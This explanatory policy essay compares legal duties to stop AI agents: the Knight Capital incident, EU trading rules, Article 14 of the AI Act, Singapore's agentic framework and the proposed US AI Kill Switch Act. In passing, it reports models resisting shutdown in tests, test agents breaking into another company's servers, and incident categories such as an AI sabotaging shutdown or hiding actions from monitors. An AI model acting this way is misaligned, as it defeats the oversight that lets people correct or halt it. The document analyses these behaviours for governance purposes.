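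If Ines revoked her assistant's authority, the system would first notify the assistant's own checkpoint, which would refuse further orders. The system would then notify the supplier's checkpoint, which would refuse any order that still arrived, and would record the revocation in the register. The contract between Ines and the supplier could state that this record counts as notice, which would make it hard for the supplier to claim that it hadn't known. If the supplier's checkpoint was offline, the supplier could still accept orders until the assistant's credential expired, but the system would log the delay and the contract could say who bears the loss.

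This is a sensible answer to the problem of apparent authority, because a technical revocation alone gives the supplier no notice. But it works best between companies that have joined the system and signed such a contract. The paper acknowledges that it depends on legislation whether an entry in the register gives notice to anyone else. It also leaves ordinary law to deal with harm to outsiders. A supplier that never joined could still argue that it relied on the assistant in good faith.

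The contract could even delay a stop. Under AULA, a revocation takes effect only after any notice period or time to fix a problem has run out. A ten-day period might be fair to a supplier that has already mixed a special glaze, but it would leave a faulty agent authorised for ten days. The paper suggests narrowing an agent's authority where a full stop would cause serious loss, so a well-drafted contract could suspend new orders at once and let existing ones finish. The paper concedes that a badly drafted contract could do more harm than it prevents.

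AULA also has no published test results yet, though its designers are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm done by agents with and without it. A footnote lists a patent application from a company called LexChip for enforcing the rules on a device's hardware, so there may be a commercial interest behind the proposal.

Such a system might be worth the legal and technical work for large companies whose agents trade with each other every day, but probably not for a pottery studio with two clay suppliers. A revocation message in AP2, and a rule that a shop can't rely on a mandate once it receives that message, would give Ines much of the same protection without a new register or a specially drafted contract.

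## Stop duties in trading law, the EU AI Act and Singapore's agent framework

Payment law lets people stop some purchases, but it doesn't require anyone to build a stop control into an agent like Ines's. Stock-market law has for years required firms that let programs trade for them to have such controls. Trading programs are much simpler than agents built on language models, but they also act under standing permissions, and faster than a person can follow.

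### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a broker in New Jersey whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs spent about 45 minutes making trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

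The program was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

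In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

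The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send that information to the router.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, so whoever was looking had to know them already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

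The technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Further customer orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders, whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to do that. Their hesitation is understandable, since disconnecting a broker's router leaves customers waiting, and they couldn't have known that the delay would cost an average of about $10 million a minute. With a rule made in advance, such as "disconnect first if an account passes ten times its limit", they wouldn't have had to make that decision during the incident.

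Knight had already missed a chance to look for such gaps. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that system without checking whether others could also send faulty orders. OpenClaw's first fix was similarly narrow, adding two of Yue's exact phrases to a list.

### What trading rules require

The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, which had applied to Knight since July 2011. The rule requires a broker to have controls that block orders exceeding preset financial limits or appearing to be mistakes or duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule is mostly meant to block bad orders before they reach the market, as an approval gate does for an agent's actions, and it doesn't prescribe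 a kill switch.

Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing a drafting error: it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The reviews behind it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An annual duty to review controls is therefore weak protection if nobody has to try stopping the system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, much less than its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

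EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The *General organisational requirements* for these firms (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) have applied since January 2018. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", which means that in an emergency a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Some agent platforms in the AI Agent Index couldn't do the equivalent, because they can only stop every agent at once.

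*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to firms from ESMA, the EU's markets authority, lets a firm meet this requirement with several switches and written procedures rather than one button, as long as "a single decision" can immediately withdraw all its orders or any part of them. By that standard, a company could keep Microsoft's three separate policies for blocking agents if one decision triggered all three.

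Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would have done little for Knight, because the 4 million trades were already complete and the router would have sent new orders a moment later. The EU regulation also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself. Under Article 15, the system must switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit is similar to the counter that Power Peg had lost.

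The regulation also requires compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, to have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to contact someone who does. Both the trader in charge and a separate risk team must watch the trading as it happens, and the risk team can't report to the trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people watching, and the firm has to test its contact procedures for nights and weekends. Shambaugh had no such way to reach MJ Rathbun's operator and had to appeal to them on his blog.

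Every year, firms must test whether their controls, including the kill function, still work at twice the highest message traffic and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. That is a sensible test, given how Knight's monitoring screen fell behind. Firms must also review and test their shutdown plans annually. But the stress tests must not affect the live trading systems, so passing one doesn't fully prove that the kill function will work when it is needed.

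### The "stop" button in Article 14

The EU's AI Act is a general law that sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its duties to those it classifies as *high-risk*. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people assigned to oversee a system can intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

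A "similar procedure" could be a list of steps, such as blocking the agent in the login system and then ending its program. It might also be a typed command like OpenClaw's. But Article 14 says people must be able to oversee the system effectively, with suitable interface tools, so a command that failed whenever somebody added an exclamation mark would be hard to defend.

The word "halt" is less clear for an agent than for a machine, and Article 14 doesn't mention schedules, credentials or sub-agents. Suppose a high-risk agent stops at 7:04 and restarts by itself at seven the next morning. Its provider could argue that ending the run was a halt. The customer could reply that a system due to restart on its own has only paused. The customer's reading seems closer to the article's purpose, but the text doesn't settle the question.

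Article 14 doesn't define a "safe state" either. For a saw, it means a blade that isn't moving. An agent that stops instantly may leave something half done, like the email promising a refund that Ines then rejected. To reach a safe state, the agent might have to keep running for a while after someone presses stop, so it can finish or undo its current step. Trading firms have the same problem, because they must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

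The Act divides oversight work between the provider and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, a provider might supply a stop button or tell customers to set up a way to revoke the agent's credentials. In the second case, a customer who never follows the instructions has no working stop.

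Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The clerk at the clay company in Section 7 could see the wrong prices but had no authority to do anything about them. If the pricing agent were high-risk, the company would have to give somebody that authority, though not necessarily the clerk. People who use AI for personal, non-work purposes don't count as deployers, so they have none of these duties.

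Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop and no schedule for testing one. It also requires the provider to enable human oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that a weaker control is enough.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the same dates for both providers' and deployers' duties. Most systems on the market before a cut-off date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers update their agents often, so the exemption may not last long, though many updates are too small to count.

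### Whether a personal assistant is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a regulated product or because of its intended use. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists eight areas where a system's use can make it high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Within these areas, the Act specifies particular uses, such as screening job applicants.

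Ines's assistant sorts mail, orders clay and posts photographs, so it seems to fall outside all eight. The classification depends on the system's purpose and very little on the permissions it holds. Article 14 therefore requires a stop button for a program that ranks job applicants, even if it can't send email, but not for an assistant that only does everyday chores, even if it can empty someone's inbox or spend their money.

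How the provider describes the assistant could change the result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose, which makes the system high-risk, if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

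Here is how the draft might apply to Ines, including a case in which she asks the assistant to rank applicants for a job at the studio:

| How the provider presents the assistant | What Ines uses it for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| For mail, orders and posts only | Mail and orders | Not high-risk |
| For any task, with no exclusions | Mail and orders | Probably high-risk |
| For any task, with hiring excluded in the terms but shown in the advertising | Mail and orders | Probably high-risk |
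| For office chores, with hiring clearly excluded everywhere | Ranking job applicants | Ines may take on the provider's duties |

A provider has to design a stop button before it knows what each customer will do, so its own description of the product is a reasonable starting point for deciding whether the button is required. The result may seem odd, because the same assistant doing the same chores can need a stop button or not depending on how the provider describes it.

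In the last case, Ines would be using the assistant for a purpose its provider had ruled out. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. A pottery studio probably couldn't redesign an AI assistant. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article, which may clarify whether merely using a product this way counts as changing its purpose.

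Ines wouldn't avoid the rules by approving each decision herself. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the draft.

An ordinary assistant therefore probably isn't covered if its provider clearly excludes the eight areas in all its materials, but providers that advertise an assistant for everything run a real risk that it will be. They have a year to rewrite their materials, and many probably will. The guidelines are a non-binding draft and may change. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

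### Singapore's advice on permissions and shutdown

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced it at the World Economic Forum in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, developed the framework and updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

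Singapore's advice on standing permissions is stricter than the EU laws. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that permissions generally be limited to what the task needs and to a set time or session. An agent shouldn't be able to pass its permissions on, and they shouldn't exceed those of the person who granted them. A central system should issue and track every agent's identity, so that the organisation can remove those it no longer needs.

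If permissions expired in this way, the clay company's agent could not keep ordering boxes for a closed warehouse unless somebody renewed its permission.

Two of the framework's case studies differ in how long an agent's permissions last. Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, authorises its payroll agent for one monthly cycle at a time, with a ceiling on the total transfer, so if everyone forgot about the agent, it couldn't pay the next month's salaries. In CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, permission to edit a file lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system, is permanent for that project or command. These durations seem the wrong way round, because shell commands can do more damage than edits. However, CodeBuddy does require new approval if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has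 approved it before.

IMDA wants organisations to require a person's approval before an agent takes high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. In a separate case study on OpenClaw, released three months after Yue lost control of her inbox, IMDA advises enforcing approvals through the system where possible, because instructions in a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten".

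The framework also suggests denying an action by default if the people who should approve it can't be reached. Ines is asleep at seven, so any reply needing her approval would wait until she wakes up. Claude's auto mode instead leaves many such decisions to a second model. IMDA's default is safer for a payment, but applying it to every routine reply would make an overnight assistant much less useful.

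IMDA suggests checking that approval is still meaningful by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve without reading, but it may also mean that most requests are harmless. Planting a few fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, would be more informative.

For stopping agents, the framework recommends matching the response to the danger:

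- A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review.
- A high-priority alert may call for halting the agent temporarily until a person has assessed it.
- A catastrophic malfunction or a compromised agent may call for termination, with a fallback to take over the work.

Organisations should also prepare ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline and limit the damage it can do. IMDA gives no deadline for any of this. The framework also doesn't explain how to deal with jobs that other companies have already accepted, which was the problem with Ines's cancelled order for boxes.

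In the framework's section on training, IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do critical work by hand, which becomes a problem when an agent malfunctions or isn't available. Losing these skills also makes people less willing to stop an agent. If nobody at the clay company remembered how to work out a quote, stopping the pricing agent would cost far more than the $500 an hour assumed in Section 7, and a manager would be more tempted to keep it running despite doubts about it.

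### Earlier proposals and standards

Many of these ideas appeared in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. It suggested that an agent's deployers could have to make sure that its user can always start a "graceful" shutdown. The user should be able to stop one kind of action, for example by revoking the agent's access to financial credentials, or shut the agent down completely.

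The paper describes someone shutting off an agent that has sent two invitations to a five-person meeting. A fallback prepared in advance could tell the two invitees that the meeting might not happen. This gives "safe state" a practical meaning for office work, which Article 14 doesn't offer. But the fallback has to send two messages after the stop, so something must still have permission to send mail. That would be unwelcome if the user had stopped the agent because of its messages. It would be safer for an ordinary program to send a fixed text than for the agent to explain itself.

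The stop duty predates OpenAI's paper. The EU adopted its trading regulation in 2016, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a "stop" button. The paper applied the idea to agents that hold credentials and act on other people's services. It may have influenced Singapore's framework, but IMDA's list of further resources includes other OpenAI guides and omits this one.

The United States and China also have official texts that address some of the same issues, though neither was written for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system that isn't behaving as intended, and to decide who is responsible for doing so. Like Singapore's framework, it is voluntary. It doesn't cover emergency government orders, which are the subject of the proposed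 AI Kill Switch Act.

China's binding 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require a service to give users a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendations, and to stop providing them immediately when a user does so. These rules give the control to the ordinary user, while the EU's trading regulation gives it to the firm and Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives it to whoever the deployer has assigned. However, switching off recommendations is much easier than stopping an agent that has orders under way.

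### How the duties compare

| | US market access rule | EU trading regulation | Article 14 of the AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary |
| Who must act | Brokers with market access | Firms that trade by algorithm | Providers of high-risk AI, and deployers for some measures | Organisations that deploy agents |
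| What must stop | Orders that break limits or look wrong | Any or all unexecuted orders, and the algorithm where necessary | The AI system, in a safe state | The agent, temporarily or for good |
| How quickly | Before the order reaches the market | Immediately, with alerts within five seconds | No time given | No time given |
| Testing | Review of controls at least once a year | Yearly tests, including at double the peak load | No fixed schedule | Before and after deployment, with no fixed schedule |
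| Standing permissions | No expiry | No expiry, but a yearly review of clients with direct access | Not mentioned | Generally limited to a set time or session |

Only Singapore's framework, which is voluntary, recommends that permissions expire automatically. The nearest binding duty is in the EU's trading regulation. Brokers that let clients send orders through the broker's own connection to the market must reassess each client's systems and controls every year, taking into account changes in staff and ownership. An agent platform could similarly ask its business customers once a year who is responsible for each agent, and suspend any agent for which nobody answers.

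The limit on repeated executions would be even easier to borrow. If Ines's assistant normally ordered clay twice a month but placed a fifth order within a week, the ordering tool could switch itself off until she turned it back on. This would catch a fault like Knight's without anyone having to notice it first, and a false alarm would cause only a short delay.

Immediate cancellation is harder to apply to AI agents. A trading firm can withdraw a waiting order because the exchange accepts a standard cancellation message. Mail hosts, shops and social networks have no common cancellation message, and a delivered email can't be withdrawn. A law requiring agents to cancel everything immediately would therefore be impossible to obey.

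Legislators could instead limit how long a service may go on accepting an agent's credentials after somebody revokes them. Many services could realistically meet a five-minute limit with short-lived tokens or live checks. The limit wouldn't undo anything the agent had already done, but the user would know when the agent's access had ended. The duty would have to fall mainly on providers and receiving services, since a user such as a pottery studio has no compliance department and can't change how its mail host checks a token.

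## The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the government order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

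The bill isn't law. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats on January 3. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

A second attempt to pass the act might go better. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the party will control both chambers. She also reports that President Trump threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, and that the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill in September. Lieu plans to release a separate AI bill, on safety, testing and disclosure, before the end of the year, according to Saxena (2026) in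 *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

### Which companies need a switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets thresholds for both the technology and the company. Developing the AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The company must offer such technology to others, for example through a website, and together with its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A firm that builds its product on another company's model can also qualify if it earns that much.

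Ines and the company that sells her clay are far below these thresholds, but the provider of her assistant's model may well be above them. A new company with a very powerful first model would be exempt until the year after its revenue reached $500 million, however dangerous the model was. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

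CISA would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop *inference*, which means running a trained model to produce output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the government considers risky
- shut the system down

All of these work from the provider's side, so they wouldn't revoke the keys Ines's program holds or cancel an order already in another company's queue.

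The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. It also doesn't require companies to test their switches, though the EU requires trading firms to test theirs every year. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these could arrive three months after the deadline for the binding rule.

### From an incident to a fine

The government could order a company to act only after a *covered incident*. The bill lists four kinds:

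- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

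Among the bill's categories of covered incident, only the one about deaths and damage requires harm. Some advanced models have tried to avoid being shut down in controlled tests, according to a supporter quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, but the same behaviour in ordinary use would count as a covered incident even if nobody was hurt.

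An emergency order would then go through these steps:

1. **Determination.** The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and decides that a covered incident has occurred. The other two don't have to agree.
2. **Order.** The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can be any of the four actions above.
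3. **Notice.** As soon as practicable, the company tells operators and users about the order and how it may affect them. It also preserves the model and the records of how it ran, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
4. **Verification.** CISA checks this through an audit, the system's records, an inspection on site or another forensic review. The Secretary also reports to Congress.
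5. **Appeal.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order.
6. **Penalties.** After a hearing, the Secretary can fine a company up to $20 million for each day that it violates the order. For other violations, such as having no working switch, the limit is $2 million a day.

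Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown at noon on a Monday and the company used its full 48 hours, the model could stay off until the following Monday while the company waited for an answer. The bill also sets no end date for an order. A right to renewed review after, say, 14 days would be easy to add and would keep an emergency measure from becoming a permanent ban through neglect.

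The fines are high enough to matter, though they are a weaker threat to the largest AI companies. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order is nearly 15 times its daily revenue.

### Three agents under the bill

| Situation | Covered incident? | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's forgotten photo trigger posts something after months of silence | No | Nothing |
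| The clay company's agent keeps quoting wrong prices | Probably not | Nothing, or at most order the provider to suspend one account |
| A model offered as an online service causes ten deaths that its developer didn't intend | Yes, if it happened outside testing | Order anything up to a full shutdown |

Ines's trigger ran as she had set it up. Her provider might have an excellent kill switch for its model, but the bill wouldn't require the provider to show her a list of her scheduled tasks, let them expire or give her a stop button.

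It is less clear whether the bill would cover the runaway pricing agent. At the $5,000 an hour assumed in Section 7, its wrong prices would take more than two years to do $100 million of damage. It could still count as a loss of control, because the bill's definition includes any unintended goal and gives disobedience in "critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context" only as an example. If hidden instructions had misled the agent into selling clay for a dollar, its goal would arguably be one that nobody at the company intended. Even so, the Department of Homeland Security presumably has higher priorities than a clay merchant's losses, and the company switches described in Section 7 would serve the merchant better.

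Knight Capital's trading program lost about $10 million a minute. If a company's AI trading agent failed in a similar way, it would reach the damage threshold and become a covered incident in roughly ten minutes. Most of the money would probably be lost before the Secretary had consulted two other officials. An order could prevent a repeat at other firms using the same model, but the trading firm would have to stop the first failure itself.

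The bill therefore applies mainly to the last situation, a catastrophe involving a large provider's model. Even then, an order based on deaths or damage can come only after they have happened. An earlier order would have to be based on one of the other three kinds of incident.

### The sponsors' case and the two incidents behind it

The sponsor's best argument concerns the government's handling of Anthropic in June (Lieu 2026, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*). The Commerce Department used export controls, which were never designed for AI emergencies, and this led to a worldwide shutdown of two models. Lieu objects that there were no defined thresholds for acting and no graduated options. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who similarly argued that the government has enormous power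 over such models but no coherent legal framework for using it. This lack of rules is a good reason to write the procedure down before the next emergency.

Lieu also points out that subways and factories have emergency stops, and that regulators can already recall dangerous food, toys and cars. His office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to have a shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence of support for the more contentious half of the bill, which gives the government power to use that capability.

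Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by both the Anthropic and the OpenAI incidents, which is doubtful in both cases. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. A weakness that researchers discover doesn't fit any of the bill's four kinds of covered incident, so the Secretary of Homeland Security probably couldn't have issued an order. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so the government could use them again.

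The OpenAI breach began inside a test, so Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill's exclusion for structured testing may cover it. The bill defines *red-teaming*, or adversarial testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would argue that it covers the whole episode. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves the test environment. Broadband Breakfast also notes that one of the models was unreleased. However, the bill defines covered technology by the cost of computing alone, so a company that qualifies through its public models might have to be able to stop its unreleased ones too.

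A legal order would also have come too late in July, because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by itself.

### When a customer's model goes offline

A shutdown would affect every business that depends on the model, including those whose agents had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that companies without a second model ready could be unable to keep working, and McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) advises businesses to have a plan. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June gave them some idea of what to prepare for.

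The bill partly answers this objection. When CISA writes its rule, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require softer measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version, but it doesn't have to act on either. Users would learn of an order after the Secretary had issued it. Only the AI company could appeal, so a hospital whose appointment system relied on the model would have no say, even if it had the most to lose.

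Businesses can partly protect themselves by setting up a fallback model from another provider. They should try it on real work beforehand, because an agent that handles refunds well with one model may handle them badly with another. Some tasks should go back to people instead. The clay company could let a fallback model answer questions about opening hours while its staff took over price quotes.

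An automatic fallback to another model can also defeat the purpose of a stop. If the danger came from the agent's instructions or permissions rather than the model, the same agent would be running again within seconds. A company should find out why the first model went offline before its agents switch. The notice to users would be more useful if the bill required it to include the reason.

### Overreach and the switch as a weakness

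The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to a failed 1993 government project. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device with a built-in way for the authorities to listen in, and within a year researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it. The article argues that a mandatory kill switch would be a similar deliberate weakness in systems that banks and power grids increasingly depend on.

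The comparison is not very convincing for models that run on a provider's own servers. Anthropic could already withdraw its models in June without any law requiring a switch. Under the bill, the company would keep the controls and the government would order it to use them. Still, a fast, well-rehearsed shutdown procedure would be valuable to an attacker or a disgruntled employee. Two-person approval, as suggested for company-wide switches in Section 7, would reduce that risk.

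CyberScoop's complaint about discretion is stronger. CISA would decide which companies and systems the law covers, and the definition of loss of control is broad enough to include minor misbehaviour. Lieu describes a shutdown as a last resort, to be used "only when nothing less will do", but the bill requires only proportionate action. A court could interpret that in much the same way, but the Secretary wouldn't have to try a milder measure first. If the sponsors intend a shutdown to be a last resort, they could add that requirement to the bill.

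The article also raises the concern that foreign governments will avoid American agents that Washington can switch off. They have had reason to do so since June, when the Commerce Department aimed its order specifically at foreign nationals. A published procedure with a right of appeal might even reassure some of them, though probably not much, because the American company holds that right.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates doubts that a shutdown law is the right priority. According to Giella, he thinks AI systems can't yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. He may be right that providers can turn off their own models today, but that doesn't settle who has the authority to order them to. Monitoring is also compatible with a shutdown law, since someone has to notice an incident before anyone can respond to it.

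### Models that no provider can switch off

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an *open-weight* model and run it without contacting the developer again. If the developer deletes the download page, existing copies keep working.

In an August interview reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, although they might later become part of an alert system. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they want once they have it.

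The bill may cover slightly more than he suggested, because it applies to companies that operate a costly enough system and offer it as a service, whether or not the weights are public. A large cloud company that earned $500 million from running an open-weight model for its customers could qualify. An order would stop the model on that company's servers, but a customer could move to a smaller host or run a copy on its own computers.

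If the duty applied to everyone who publishes weights, developers could comply only by not publishing, because they can't promise to shut down copies they don't control. The trade group NetChoice objected to an earlier California bill, arguing that its kill-switch requirement would end open-source AI development. Leaving open-weight models out avoids that outcome, but it lets someone planning harm choose a model the government has no way to switch off.

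The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bipartisan bill, introduced in September, might help more with such models. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who builds and operates them, and letting people grant and revoke their access. A mail host that followed these standards could refuse a revoked agent regardless of which model it used or where that model ran. This would also be closer to what Ines and the clay company need, but the standards would take time to write, and a mail host would still have to adopt them.
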